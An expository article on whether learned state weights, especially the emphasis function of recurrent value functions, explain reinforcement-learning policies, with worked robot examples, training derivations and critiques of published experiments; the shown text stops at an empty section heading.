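# State weights as explanations of reinforcement-learning policies

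## What it means for a state to matter to a policy

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to act so as to collect as much numerical reward as it can. Everything the agent interacts with is its environment. Some methods also give each situation, or state, the agent can be in a number, called a state weight, that measures how much that state counts. State weights are usually used in training, but some researchers also read them as explanations, on the view that a high weight marks a state on which the agent's behaviour depends. *Recurrent Value Functions* (Thodoroff, Anand and colleagues, 2019) explains its learned weight, the emphasis function, by asking whether giving a state a different value would significantly alter the policy. This question is ambiguous because an experimenter could change at least three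 different things to test it.

### A robot at a junction

Suppose a delivery robot drives along a corridor to a T-junction, where it turns left or right. The state is the robot's situation at one moment, including its position and anything else that affects what happens next, such as the battery level or the sign on the wall. Turning left and turning right are actions. The policy is the rule that gives the agent (here, the robot) an action, or a probability for each action, in each state. Both "always turn left" and "turn left with probability 0.8" are policies. An episode is one run from start to finish, and a trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in that run.

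Suppose a depot one step down the left branch gives a reward of 10, and a depot one step down the right branch gives 8. The return is the sum of rewards over an episode, with later rewards usually discounted. Murphy (2024), in the overview *Reinforcement Learning*, writes it as G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where each r is the reward at one step and the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, turning left gives no reward immediately and 10 one step later, for a return of 9. Turning right has a return of 7.2. These returns are action values. An action value is the return the agent can expect if it takes a given action in a state and then follows its policy.

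The state value is the return the agent can expect if it follows its policy from a given state on. At the junction it is 9 for a robot that always turns left, and 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 7.2 = 8.64 for one that turns left four times in five. The last stretch of corridor before the junction has a value of 8.1 for the robot that always turns left, although the robot has nothing to decide there. A high state value therefore does not indicate an important decision.

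State values alone do not determine what the agent does, either. A robot with action values can follow the greedy policy, which picks the action with the highest value. A robot with only the values of places also needs a map of where each turn leads before it can compare the turns. Many methods avoid this problem by learning the policy directly and using a value estimate to help with training. In these actor-critic methods, the actor chooses actions and the critic estimates values. The algorithms in *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020), a large empirical study, maintain two neural networks, one for the current policy and one for its value.

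Training uses the critic's estimate of a state's value to judge the actor's actions. An action's advantage is its value minus the state's value, and it measures how much better or worse the action is than the policy's average in that state. For the robot that turns left four times in five, the advantage of left is 9 − 8.64 = 0.36 and that of right is 7.2 − 8.64 = −1.44, so training makes the actor more likely to turn left. The actor doesn't use the critic once training ends. If the two networks are separate, an engineer could delete the critic from the finished robot and it would drive exactly as before. An explanation of the policy that relies on a number from the critic therefore has to show how that number relates to the actor's choices.

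### Which moment, or which feature

"Importance" can refer to which moments of a trajectory matter or to which features of a single state matter. For the robot, the obvious candidate for an important moment is the junction, since it has no choice to make anywhere else. Asking which features matter there means asking whether the robot turns because of the sign, the battery level or the colour of the floor. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025), which reviews more than 250 papers, groups the identification of critical time-steps with explanations of a sequence of behaviour, and the ranking of features with explanations of a single action.

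The terminology in the literature is confusing. *Causal Explanation for Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2022) uses "state importance" for a list of numbers, one per feature. In its running example, a policy decides how much to water a crop, and the list might give 0.8 to humidity and 0.1 each to crop weight and radiation. The paper also defines "temporal importance", which measures the effect of an earlier state or action on the present action but does not rank moments by how much they matter to the episode.

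A state weight is one number for the whole state, so it can rank the junction above the corridor, but it cannot show whether the sign or the floor matters more within a state.

### Three ways of changing a state

"Would changing this state alter the policy?" could describe any of three interventions.

| Intervention | What changes | What stays fixed | What an experimenter can measure |
|---|---|---|---|
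| Value change | The value assigned to the state | The environment, the observations and the rule that turns values into actions or training updates | The chosen action or the action probabilities, at once or after more training; then the return |
| Observation change | What the agent observes in the state | The agent's learned parameters and the real situation | The chosen action or the action probabilities; the return if the run continues |
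| Action change | The action taken in the state | The policy and what it observes there | The return, or the actions that follow |

Changing the estimated values of states changes the robot's action only if it reverses a comparison between actions. Suppose the robot chooses by looking one step ahead on its map, and someone raises the estimated value of the right branch from 8 to 12. Turning right is now worth 0.9 × 12 = 10.8, against 9 for turning left, so the robot turns right. If the estimate rises only from 8 to 9, turning right is worth 8.1 and the robot still turns left. It also still turns left if 5 is added to the original estimates for both branches, even though both rise by at least half.

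Changing the value of the junction itself does not change which way the robot turns there, because the robot compares only the values of the two branches. The edit could matter only at an earlier fork, where one route leads to the junction and another avoids it. Changing a state's value may therefore alter the policy without altering what the agent does in that state.

For a robot with a separate actor, editing the critic has no immediate effect. The edit can change the actor only through further training, so the experimenter has to decide how long to train and whether the critic may correct the edited value during that training. Without those details, the question has no definite answer.

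An observation change alters what the agent perceives but not the estimates. The robot stands at the same junction, but its camera shows a sign that points the other way. Murphy stresses that the state of the world differs from the observation: a robot in a maze may see only what is in front of it, and the same image of a door could come from many places that call for different actions. If the robot also remembers past observations, a false sign at one step may affect its turns several steps later.

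Deciding what to hold fixed when changing one feature of a state is harder than it looks. Wang and colleagues simulate a car that must cover a set distance as fast as possible and stop at the end. Its policy is to accelerate fully until the remaining distance reaches a threshold and then brake. The car observes both its distance from the start and its distance to the end, but the policy uses only the latter. Changing the distance from the start alone never changes the action, so a saliency map, which scores each input by how the output responds to it, would give that feature zero throughout. But a car cannot be further from the start without being nearer the end. When Wang and colleagues let the remaining distance adjust to match, both distances reach the same peak importance, 0.502, around the moment of braking.

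Saliency maps give distance from the start a score of zero because this policy does not use it as an input. The car's action still depends on that distance through another input. The zero has been counted as a failing of saliency maps, but it seems fairer to call it the right answer to a narrower question. Both findings are true, and readers need to know whether a method measures direct use of an input or also indirect dependence.

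In an action change, the experimenter overrides the agent. If the experimenter forces the robot right at the junction and then lets the policy take over again, the return falls from 9 to 7.2. The chosen action cannot be the measurement, because the experimenter dictated it. The intervention tests how much the outcome depends on the policy's usual action in that state, not whether the policy would change.

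A state can rank as very important when we change the robot's observation but unimportant when we change its action, or the reverse. Suppose both depots give a reward of 10 and the robot follows the sign at the junction. A false sign always changes its turn, but forcing it to turn the other way doesn't reduce its reward. Now suppose the right branch ends in a stairwell and the policy is to turn left whatever the robot sees. No false observation changes the turn, but a single forced right turn wrecks the robot. The junction in this second building matters enormously to the outcome, even though the policy doesn't respond to what the robot sees there.

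### What to measure

Whether a state appears to matter can depend on the measurement, even when the intervention stays the same. Raising the right branch's value from 8 to 9 did not change the greedy robot's action. Suppose the robot instead follows a Boltzmann policy, which gives each action a probability proportional to the exponential of its value divided by a temperature (here 1). The same edit then lowers the probability of turning left from 0.86 to 0.71. Left is still the most probable action, so recording only that action would show no effect.

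The opposite error occurs when two actions have nearly equal estimated rewards. Murphy tabulates pairs of such estimates, which change from 4.90 and 5.10 in one row to 5.05 and 4.95 in the next. Under a policy that picks the action with the higher estimate except for occasional random exploration, the probability of the first action jumps from 0.05 to 0.95. Under a Boltzmann policy, it rises from 0.45 to 0.53. The same small shift looks like a reversal of the policy or a slight drift, depending on how the agent turns estimates into actions.

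Wang and colleagues encountered this problem in blackjack, where the agent either draws a card or sticks. Changing the player's total by one point left the action unchanged at most steps, so the total scored zero at those steps, even though card players consider it crucial. They therefore also measured how much the action value changed, and found those scores more reasonable for blackjack. However, they note that a value-based score can mark a feature as important even when it has no effect on the policy's actions. For example, crop pests reduce the harvest, and so lower the value of every watering decision, but they do not affect how much water the policy gives. Wang and colleagues recommend measuring actions by default and values as a supplement, which seems right when the question is what the policy depends on.

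### Faithfulness

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it matches what determines the policy's behaviour. This is a stricter requirement than accurate prediction. Suppose the corridor floor happens to be blue before every junction where the sign points left. An observer who has never noticed the signs can predict every left turn from the floor. But the sign causes the turn, so the robot would still turn left if the floor were repainted, and might not if the sign were covered. Recordings of ordinary runs cannot show which one matters, because the blue floor and the left-pointing sign always occur together in them. Finding out requires an intervention, which means setting the floor colour or the sign by hand rather than selecting cases where the floor was already blue.

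For some purposes, prediction is enough. A supervisor who wants to know when the robot will turn in this building can predict this from the floor. More is needed if the explanation must also hold in a building with different floors, or if an engineer must use it to decide what to repair.

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, draw a related distinction for driving models that write out their reasoning before they steer. Reasoning is functional if it improves the driving and faithful if it reflects the process that selects the action, and it can be functional without being faithful. In their example, a car changes lanes and the model's written reasoning mentions a fallen tree. If the tree is the reason for the lane change, the car should carry straight on when the tree is edited out of the image. In a preliminary check on 200 driving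 scenes, they compared a model before and after reinforcement learning and found that its predicted path often improved even where its written reasoning stayed the same or got worse. This is weak evidence of unfaithfulness, because the annotation rated whether the reasoning fitted the scene, not whether it determined the steering. It does show that better performance doesn't guarantee a better explanation.

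Their logical point is stronger. They check whether the description in each trace fits the scene, the justification fits the description, and the manoeuvre fits the justification. A faithful trace must pass these checks, but a model can also pass them all while computing the action without using the written reasoning, which would make the text an after-the-fact rationalisation. To rule that out, one would have to overwrite the stated decision, for example from "keep lane" to "turn right", and see whether the car turns.

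Like verbal explanations, state weights can look right and still be wrong. People find an explanation plausible when it matches what they would have attended to themselves, which depends on them and not on the policy. Suppose the delivery robot has a clock, and its policy has learned to turn left twelve seconds after departure. A weight that peaks at the junction would seem right to anyone who watched the robot drive. But covering the camera at the junction would not change what the robot does, and moving the junction two metres down the corridor would make it drive into a wall.

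## Recurrent value functions and the weight learned for each state

Thodoroff and colleagues designed recurrent value functions to make a critic's estimates less noisy. Their method blends the critic's estimate for the current state with its estimates for the states just before it, using a weight that an emphasis function gives each state. They trained this weight only to make the value estimates more accurate. The idea that it also shows which states matter to the policy came from looking at a trained agent afterwards.

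### Noisy value estimates

A critic learns from noisy samples. Two runs from the same state can earn different returns, and sensor readings of the same state can vary from one moment to the next. The critic's estimates therefore have variance, meaning they scatter around the true values. The actor learns from advantages computed from these estimates, so it needs more experience when the variance is higher.

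Suppose the critic of the delivery robot that always turns left has learned the right values for the last stretch of corridor, 8.1, and for the junction, 9. One day a smudge on the camera lens lowers the estimate for the junction to 4. The estimate from one step earlier is now closer to the junction's true value than the new one. A blend of one part new to four parts old gives 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 8.1 = 7.28, which is much closer to 9 than the new estimate alone.

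Exponential smoothing, a standard way to reduce noise in a series of measurements, blends each new reading into a running estimate. If the errors are independent from step to step and the newest reading always has a weight of 0.2, smoothing eventually cuts the error variance to about a ninth of its original value. *Temporal Regularization for Markov Decision Process* (Thodoroff, Durand and colleagues, 2018) had already explored smoothing value estimates along trajectories. Such methods introduce some bias, meaning error in a consistent direction.

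The bias is worst where the true value changes abruptly. If the robot rolls over the edge of a stairwell, its value drops from 9 to 0 in one step, but the same blend still gives 7.2. Thodoroff and colleagues give the example of an agent falling off a cliff. They let the weight vary by state, so it can be low where the critic's estimate is unreliable and high where the value has really changed. They define an important state as one whose value differs significantly from the previous values along the trajectory.

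An earlier workshop version of the work, *Recurrent Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Thodoroff, Anand and colleagues, 2019), adds bounded rationality as a motive. This is the idea that a brain has limited capacity to learn and store information. On this view, a good learner should be able to ignore some states altogether.

### The recurrent estimate

Let V(sₜ) be the critic's ordinary estimate for the state at time t, which depends on that state alone. The recurrent value function replaces it with

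Vᵝ(sₜ) = β(sₜ)V(sₜ) + (1 − β(sₜ))Vᵝ(sₜ₋₁)

where β(sₜ), the emphasis function, is a number between 0 and 1. If β is 1, the history drops out and the estimate is the ordinary one. If β is 0, the previous estimate carries over unchanged and the current state contributes nothing. The first state of an episode has no predecessor, so the algorithm starts with Vᵝ(s₀) = V(s₀).

Because the formula includes the previous estimate, two runs that reach the same state along different paths can end up with different values of Vᵝ for it, whereas an ordinary critic would give both the same estimate. The weight β(sₜ) depends only on the state.

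Long short-term memory networks (LSTMs) and gated recurrent units (GRUs), two kinds of neural network with a memory, have similar gates that control how much of the memory each new input overwrites. These gates act on many internal numbers at once, whereas the emphasis function acts on a single number, the final value estimate, which makes it tempting to plot the function and look for a meaning.

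### How training sets the weight

The critic now has two sets of parameters to learn, one for V and one for β. Training adjusts both to reduce the same loss,

L = E[(T − Vᵝ(sₜ))²]

which is the average squared gap between a target T and the recurrent estimate. Ideally T would be the true value of the state. In practice nobody knows the true value, so the target is an estimate built from the rewards that actually followed. The simplest version, TD(0), adds the next reward to the discounted estimate for the next state. Other versions wait for several rewards, or for the whole episode.

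The update for β is easiest to see when each state has its own parameter ω and β = σ(ω), where σ is the sigmoid, a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. In the workshop version, Thodoroff and colleagues derive the rule

ω ← ω + α · β(1 − β) · (T − Vᵝ(sₜ)) · (V(sₜ) − Vᵝ(sₜ₋₁))

where α is the learning rate. The factor β(1 − β) is never negative, so the direction of the change depends only on the signs of the two differences.

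| | Target above the recurrent estimate | Target below the recurrent estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Current value above the previous estimate | β rises | β falls |
| Current value below the previous estimate | β falls | β rises |

Raising β always moves the blend towards the current value, and the rule raises β exactly when that movement is towards the target.

Suppose the target is 1.0, the current value 0.8, the previous estimate 0.2 and β 0.5. The recurrent estimate is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5, which is 0.5 below the target. The current value is 0.6 above the previous estimate. Both differences are positive, so β rises. The change in ω is α × 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.075α. If the learning rate α is 1, ω goes from 0 to 0.075 and β from 0.5 to about 0.519. If the target were 0.1 instead, the estimate would be too high and β would fall.

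Thodoroff and colleagues say the update puts more emphasis on whichever of the two estimates is closer to the target. This is right when β is 0.5 but not in general. With a target of 0.6 and the same current value and previous estimate, the current value is closer, yet if β is already 0.9, the blend is 0.74 and β falls. If these three numbers stayed fixed, β would settle at two thirds, where the blend equals 0.6. If the target lies outside the range between the two estimates, as 1.0 does, β keeps drifting towards 0 or 1. A learned β is therefore a mixing proportion, and its size depends on the previous estimate as much as on the state.

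When the current value equals the previous estimate, the last factor in the update is zero and β stays at its current level, high or low, because the blend is the same for any β. If one neural network computes β for all states, learning in other states can still shift it. The factor β(1 − β) also shrinks as β approaches 0 or 1, so extreme weights change slowly.

That slowness can cause problems while the policy is still improving. In the workshop version, Thodoroff and colleagues warn that a state the critic can safely ignore early in training may become essential once the policy changes, and they suggest keeping β away from its extremes so that it can recover. They also found β easier to learn with targets that extend further into the future, since the update can separate good estimates from bad ones only if the target is more accurate than both.

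### How much each past state contributes

The previous estimate is itself a blend, so the formula can be unrolled back to the start of the episode. The share of an earlier state sᵢ in the estimate at time t is

Cₜ(sᵢ) = βᵢ × (1 − βᵢ₊₁) × … × (1 − βₜ)

which is the state's own weight, multiplied by what every later state leaves over. Consider an episode of three states with β at 0.1 for the last two. The latest state contributes 0.10. The middle state contributes 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, and the first state supplies the rest, 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. An estimate for the third state is then mostly an estimate for the first.

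A state can have a high weight but a small share of the final estimate. If β rises to 0.9 at both of the last two states, the middle state's share is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, the same as before, although its weight is nine times as high. The share is small because the next state also has a high weight. A high β guarantees only that a state dominates the estimate at the moment the agent visits it.

When the estimate at time t is wrong, training corrects V at each earlier state roughly in proportion to that state's share in the estimate. In a neural network, the exact correction requires propagating the error back through the whole trajectory, so Thodoroff and colleagues offer an approximation that needs less computation, a running sum called an eligibility trace. In the workshop version, they describe the extreme cases for a table with one entry per state. A state with β at 0 always keeps its initial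 value, and errors that arise there are used to correct earlier states. If β is 1, the state keeps receiving corrections until the agent meets another state with β at 1.

This arrangement misdirects some updates. In the three-state example, the error at the last step mostly measures how wrong the first state's value was, but a little of the correction still goes to the middle state. The damage is limited because a state that has little to do with the error also receives little of the correction.

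Thodoroff and colleagues use this observation to prove that a simplified version of the method converges. The proof assumes a table with one entry per state, TD(0) targets, a fixed policy, fixed weights and an environment in which the agent visits every state infinitely often. All rewards must be positive, and the smallest must be greater than the discount factor times the largest. With a discount factor of 0.9, every reward would have to be within 10% of the largest. In the workshop version, Thodoroff and colleagues call this condition on rewards the proof's most restrictive assumption and say they never saw the method diverge in practice.

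The proof may also require the learner to skip updates to states whose share is below a threshold. For a discount factor of 0.5 and D of 0.8, Thodoroff and colleagues give 0.33 as a sufficient threshold. This looks like a slip, because putting the same numbers into the theorem's condition gives at least 0.85, even if all rewards are equal. With a threshold that high, only states that make up almost all of the estimate would receive updates, so the theorem covers very little smoothing. The theorem also holds β fixed, so it can't be used to predict which weights training will find.

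### A chain with two states that look the same

The clearest demonstration of the method is a small artificial problem in which three short chains of states form a Y. The agent starts at the base and goes up or down at the fork with equal probability. The upper branch ends in a reward of +1, the lower branch ends in a reward of −1, and no other step gives a reward. With a discount factor of 0.9, a state S4 on the upper branch has a true value of 0.9, and its counterpart S5 on the lower branch has a true value of −0.9. The two states are aliased, meaning they look identical to the agent.

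An ordinary critic must give S4 and S5 the same value because they produce the same observation. Half of its samples from there lead to +1 and half to −1, so it learns a value close to 0 for both states and is wrong by about 0.9 each time. A critic with a recurrent value function can also use S2 and S3, which come earlier on the two branches and look different. Thodoroff and colleagues found that β fell towards 0 on the aliased states, so the estimate from S2 carried over to S4 and the estimate from S3 to S5. The error on the aliased states almost vanished, averaged over 20 runs with different random seeds.

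They also ran a version with the weights set by hand to the best values, which were 1 at the fork, S2 and S3, and 0 everywhere else. They compared the method with a GRU, which could in principle remember which branch the agent had taken. They tried six sizes of GRU and tuned each method separately. The GRU needed about ten times as many episodes to learn the right values. They attribute this to their method needing only one number to ignore an uninformative state, while the GRU needs many parameters to work out the hidden state.

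The formula copies an earlier value forward without undoing the discount, so the copy cannot be exact here. S2 is at least one step further from the reward than S4, so its true value is at most 0.81. The learned V at S2 is presumably a compromise. The error would be larger in environments that give a constant reward at every step, because the value of the past state includes a reward the agent has already collected. For those environments, Thodoroff and colleagues suggest subtracting the last reward from the previous estimate before blending.

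The chain also suits the method unusually well, because the value estimate from one branch state earlier already contains everything the critic needs. If S2 and S3 looked alike too, smoothing could only carry forward the estimate from the fork, which is 0 because the two rewards cancel out, and it would do no better than an ordinary critic. A GRU could still succeed if the agent had seen some other clue to the branch. The tenfold advantage therefore shows that smoothing can be much more efficient than memory when past values contain the missing information, but it should not be taken as typical.

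This experiment is useful for interpreting β because the right answer is known. The weight went to 0 at states with a great deal at stake, because the critic could not tell them apart. The agent makes no choices in the chain, since the branch is random.

In a second test of value estimation alone, the agent had to balance a pole on a moving cart. Thodoroff and colleagues kept the policy fixed, trained a linear critic on 5,000 transitions at a time, and checked its estimates at 2,000 random states, averaging over 40 such samples. The recurrent method made about the same error as conventional eligibility traces, and both did better than TD(0). The gains were small. Co-author Nishanth Anand Vemgal's master's thesis, *Temporal Credit Assignment via Traces in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), reprints the work with readable axes, which show that the whole plot spans errors from about 1.36 to 1.44.

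### Simulated robots with noisy sensors

Thodoroff and colleagues ran their larger experiments in MuJoCo, a physics simulator that researchers often use to test control methods. The five tasks were to control a swimmer, a two-legged walker, a one-legged hopper, a running "half cheetah" and a cart that balances a double pendulum. They modified the critics of two actor-critic algorithms, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) and A2C, and gave β its own network with the same architecture as the value network. They propagated the error back through five time steps because ten brought no further benefit.

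Without sensor noise, the modified PPO earned slightly more reward than ordinary PPO on several tasks. With random noise added to the observations, ordinary PPO got much worse, and the modified version did significantly better on all five tasks. It also beat two versions of PPO with an LSTM. Both versions of A2C performed poorly at first. Thodoroff and colleagues then trained them for longer and saw the same pattern as with PPO once A2C had begun to learn a task.

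The amount of noise added is unclear. The text gives a normal distribution, N(0, 1), while the caption of the results figure gives N(0, 0.1). Vemgal repeats both values in the thesis, but the plots are labelled "Noise 0" and "Noise 0.1", which makes the smaller value more likely. Even then, 0.1 could be the standard deviation or the variance. If it is the variance, the standard deviation is about 0.32, roughly three times as large.

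"Robust" here means more robust than PPO. The thesis plots the double pendulum's reward on a scale that reaches 8,000 without noise and only 4,000 with it, so even the best method seems to have lost about half of its reward. The size of the noise-free gains is also hard to judge, because the plots show 68% confidence intervals over 20 seeds, and 95% intervals would be about twice as wide. The evidence for the gains under noise is better. Thodoroff and colleagues chose the settings on 10 seeds and reported results on 20 new ones. They also checked that ordinary PPO did not improve when given a larger network to match their method's extra parameters. Training took twice as long with their method.

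The workshop version reports one other result on stability, from a task in which a simulated cart had to keep a single pendulum upright. Even after ordinary PPO had learned the task, its reward sometimes collapsed. Thodoroff and colleagues counted an average of 5.91 drops below 900 points over 500,000 steps with ordinary PPO and 3.53 with the recurrent version, or 40% fewer.

Thodoroff and colleagues changed only the critic, so all of these gains came through the actor's training. The better rewards are evidence that the weights helped the critic train the actor, but they don't show what the actor learned to respond to.

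### Two learned weights up close

In the workshop version, Thodoroff and colleagues follow β along a trajectory in Mountain Car, a standard task in which a weak car must build up speed to climb out of a valley. As the car climbs the right-hand slope, it either has enough speed to reach the top or will roll back down. Early in training, the value network does not reliably distinguish the two cases, and its estimate dips around step 100 even on a run that is about to succeed. β drops sharply at that point, so the previous estimate carries over and the smoothed value comes closer to the target. With more training, the dip disappears and, they write, the average β goes to 1.

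In this example the weight tracks a fault in the value network, and it changes when the fault goes away. (The average β in the workshop's own plot for Mountain Car has a scale that stops at 0.5, which is hard to square with an average of 1. Their best settings included a penalty that pushes β down, so the plot and the description may come from different runs.)

The interpretation of β as a guide to the policy comes from an experiment with the hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that moves by jumping. After training, Thodoroff and colleagues plotted β along a trajectory and found that it rose and fell in a regular cycle, which they divided into four phases. β was high in phases 1 and 3, when the robot was taking off or landing, and low in phases 2 and 4, when it was in the air.

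They interpret the high phases as moments of important decision and the low phases as moments when the agent has only trivial actions to perform. Their question about giving a state a different value is based on this pattern. It implies a different idea of importance from the one in their introduction, which compares a state's value with the values before it and does not mention the policy.

They also describe the emphasis function as having learned to ignore the other states, but β on the hopper stays between roughly 0.2 and 0.5 on the axes in Vemgal's thesis. At 0.2, the current state still supplies a fifth of the estimate, and after five such steps in the air only a third of the estimate from take-off remains. At 0.5, only 3% would remain after five steps. The critic relies more on earlier estimates during flight than at take-off or landing, but it never comes close to ignoring the current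 state.

If β did pick out the important states, it would have uses beyond explanation. Thodoroff and colleagues suggest starting exploration from states with a high β, or replaying those states more often in training. They liken β to the "interest" weight in emphatic temporal-difference learning, and suspect it is related to bottleneck states and to whether the agent can undo an action. They present these ideas as future work and report no tests of them.

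The published evidence for this interpretation of the hopper is a row of still images, a plot of β over about 90 time steps and a video. For the other four tasks, Thodoroff and colleagues report only how the mean and standard deviation of β changed during training, which cannot show where in a movement the weight was high. They do not state how they drew the boundaries between phases, or how many of the trained hoppers showed the cycle. In the workshop version, they also report seeing the pattern without any penalty on β, and similar behaviour with the penalty, though β was then lower on average and varied less.

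The preprint, the workshop paper and the thesis probably don't report three independent observations, because all three link to the same video and the two readable plots cover the same ranges. None of them includes an experiment that gives a state a different value and measures the effect on the policy.

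## Whether that weight shows what would alter the policy

Even without a direct test, Thodoroff and colleagues' interpretation could be right if it followed from how β is trained. Training would have to raise β at states where a different value would alter the policy and lower it elsewhere. Nothing in the method does this directly, and the indirect mechanisms are weak.

### What the loss rewards

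The squared-error loss for β contains no action probabilities or comparison between actions. The policy affects β only through the states the agent visits and the rewards that follow.

In a simple case, a short calculation shows what the loss does reward. Suppose each state has its own V and its own β, the policy stays the same, and P is the previous estimate with which the agent arrives. P can differ from visit to visit. If training can pick the best V for any β, the loss over many visits to a state is smallest when

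1 − β = Cov(T, P) / Var(P)

with β kept between 0 and 1. The right-hand side is the slope of the straight line that best predicts the target T from P. So β should be low at a state if visits that arrive with a higher estimate also go on to earn more. It should be 1 if the previous estimate adds nothing to what the critic can learn from the state itself.

The two identical-looking states in the Y-chain fit this formula. An agent that arrives with a positive estimate goes on to earn +1 and one that arrives with a negative estimate earns −1, so the slope is about 1 and β goes to 0. When the agent observes everything that affects its future rewards, its history is irrelevant once it knows the state, and the best β is 1. This fits Mountain Car, where, according to the workshop paper, the average β rose to 1 as the critic improved.

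Neural networks share parameters between states, so the formula is only a guide for them. It still suggests that a β well below 1 indicates a shortcoming in the critic or its inputs, such as sensor noise, states that look alike, or a value the network has not learned yet.

### How a value can reach the actor

Since a value change can reach a separate actor only through training, its effect depends on where the value appears in the actor's update.

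The simplest policy-gradient methods, which need no critic, run the policy, record the return that followed each action, and make the action more likely in proportion to that return. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) explains that complete runs provide unbiased samples of the gradient. Each update is noisy, but the average update points towards a higher expected return.

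To reduce the noise, many methods subtract a baseline b from the return, usually the critic's value for the current state. The expected gradient is then

E[∇ log π(a|s) · (G − b)]

where π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s and G is the return. The baseline contributes b times the sum over actions of π(a|s)∇ log π(a|s). That sum equals the gradient of the total probability, which is always 1, so it is zero. The baseline can reverse individual updates, but it leaves their average unchanged.

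The delivery robot that turns left four times in five shows the cancellation. Its returns are 9 for left and 7.2 for right. If the actor stores a preference for each turn and converts preferences into probabilities with a softmax, the average push on the preference for left is

0.8 × 0.2 × [(9 − b) − (7.2 − b)] = 0.288

for any b. A baseline of 100 would make learning extremely noisy, but on average the robot would still learn to turn left. The recurrent estimate Vᵝ can serve as a baseline too, because it depends on the past and not on the action the agent is about to take. (In PPO the cancellation is only approximate. PPO limits how far each batch of data can move the action probabilities, and the limit works differently for positive and negative advantages.)

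With a bootstrapped target, which relies on the critic's own estimates (such as TD(0)'s r + γV(s′)), an error in the value of one next state does not cancel, because different actions lead to different next states. Raising the critic's value for the right branch from 8 to 12 changes the average push to 0.16 × (9 − 10.8) = −0.288, so training now turns the robot away from the better depot.

PPO usually mixes observed rewards with bootstrapped values, in proportions set by a parameter λ. The next state's value then has a coefficient of γ(1 − λ) in the advantage. With the common settings γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, this coefficient is about 0.05, so raising one state's value by 1 would raise the advantage of the action leading there by only about 0.05.

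Thodoroff and colleagues write their targets with the ordinary V. The convergence proof uses r + γV(sₜ₊₁), and the PPO target also includes only the parameters of V. They do not state whether the actor's advantages use V or Vᵝ. If the advantages use V, β can affect the actor only by changing how V learns.

If they use Vᵝ, β can affect the policy more directly. Two actions from the same state share the same previous estimate, so if both next states have a β of 0.2, the difference between their recurrent values is a fifth of the difference between their ordinary values. A low β would then weaken what the actor learns from bootstrapped values about the preceding action. This is the best mechanical argument for a link between β and the policy, although the relevant β is that of the states after the decision.

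Errors in a critic's value estimates can have lasting effects on a policy. In *Approximate Next Policy Sampling* (2026), PPO began updating its policy in Four Rooms, a small standard maze, while its value estimates were still badly wrong. The policy then avoided some regions and never gathered the data that would have corrected the estimates there. Around iteration 80, PPO lost much of what it had learned. The paper's alternative keeps the target policy fixed until the estimates settle, which took until round 30 for the first policy.

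One way to test the interpretation is to edit the critic's value for a state. Raising the value may attract the agent there, so the critic soon corrects the edit, whereas lowering it may keep the agent away, so the error persists. The same state could therefore look unimportant after an upward edit and important after a downward one.

### Two junctions

The interpretation is most likely to hold for an agent that chooses actions by looking up values, because changing a value can then change its actions immediately. Suppose such an agent meets two junctions, with a discount factor of 0.9 and no immediate reward for moving. Junction 1 leads to states with values of 1.0 and 0.9, and junction 2 leads to states with values of 1.0 and −1.0. An experimenter raises the value of the worse state at each junction by 0.3.

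| | Junction 1 | Junction 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Action values before the edit | 0.90 and 0.81 | 0.90 and −0.90 |
| Action values after the edit | 0.90 and 1.08 | 0.90 and −0.63 |
| Does the greedy choice flip? | Yes | No |
| Rise needed to flip it | More than 0.1 | More than 2.0 |
| True cost of the wrong choice | 0.09 | 1.80 |

The edit changes the policy only at junction 1, but a wrong turn at junction 2 loses twenty times as much value. In general, to flip a greedy choice, the worse state's value has to rise by more than the action gap divided by the discount factor, so choices with larger gaps are harder to flip. Asking which value changes would alter the policy therefore tends to pick out the decisions where a wrong choice loses the least.

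The ranking here is the same if the agent chooses its turns probabilistically. Under a Boltzmann policy with a temperature of 1, the edit lowers the probability of the better turn from 0.52 to 0.46 at junction 1, and from 0.86 to 0.82 at junction 2.

To make the test precise, an experimenter needs a measure of policy change. Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, use

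W(π, π′|s) = ½ Σₐ |π(a|s) − π′(a|s)|

which is the amount of probability that moves from some actions to others in state s. For a greedy policy it is 1 if the choice flips and 0 if it doesn't. A value-change test for a state x would add a fixed amount to V(x), derive the new policy π′, and average W over the states the agent visits. With a separate actor, the experimenter would train two copies for the same number of updates, one with the edit and one without, and compare their policies.

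"Significantly" could also refer to the consequences of a change. An influential theory of why animals' brains replay memories offers a formula for this. The theory treats each replayed memory as an update to an action value and ranks updates by the extra reward they should bring. Antonov and Dayan (2025), in *Exploring replay*, describe the ranking as the product of two terms, gain and need. Gain is the expected improvement in the policy at the updated state:

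Gain = Σₐ [π_new(a|s) − π_old(a|s)] · q_new(s, a)

where q_new is the action value after the update. Need is the number of times the agent expects to visit that state, with later visits discounted.

If the extra 0.3 is correct, the gain at junction 1 is 1.08 − 0.90 = 0.18, so the update is worth 0.36 to an agent that expects two discounted visits there. The gain at junction 2 is 0, however often the agent goes there, because the choice stays the same. An update there is valuable only if it reverses the choice. If the agent learned that the good branch was really worth −2.0, it would switch to the other one and gain −0.90 − (−1.80) = 0.90 per visit.

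Gain relies on the new estimates being right. If the extra 0.3 is a mistake, the agent still calculates a gain of 0.18 but loses 0.09 each time it reaches junction 1.

β includes neither term. If the values of both branches rise by 5, the greedy choice stays the same and the gain is 0, but the jump in value can still alter β. Need also depends on where the agent is now, so the importance of an update changes during an episode, whereas β gives a state the same number on every visit.

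Even gain depends on what counts as an improvement. Antonov and Dayan consider an agent choosing between two levers. One pays out with a known probability of 0.51, while the other has an expected probability of 0.50 but might be much better or worse. Updating the value of the uncertain lever has the larger gain if the agent considers what it could learn and use later, but updating the value of the known lever has the larger gain if the agent treats both probabilities as certain.

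### How often greedy actions flip

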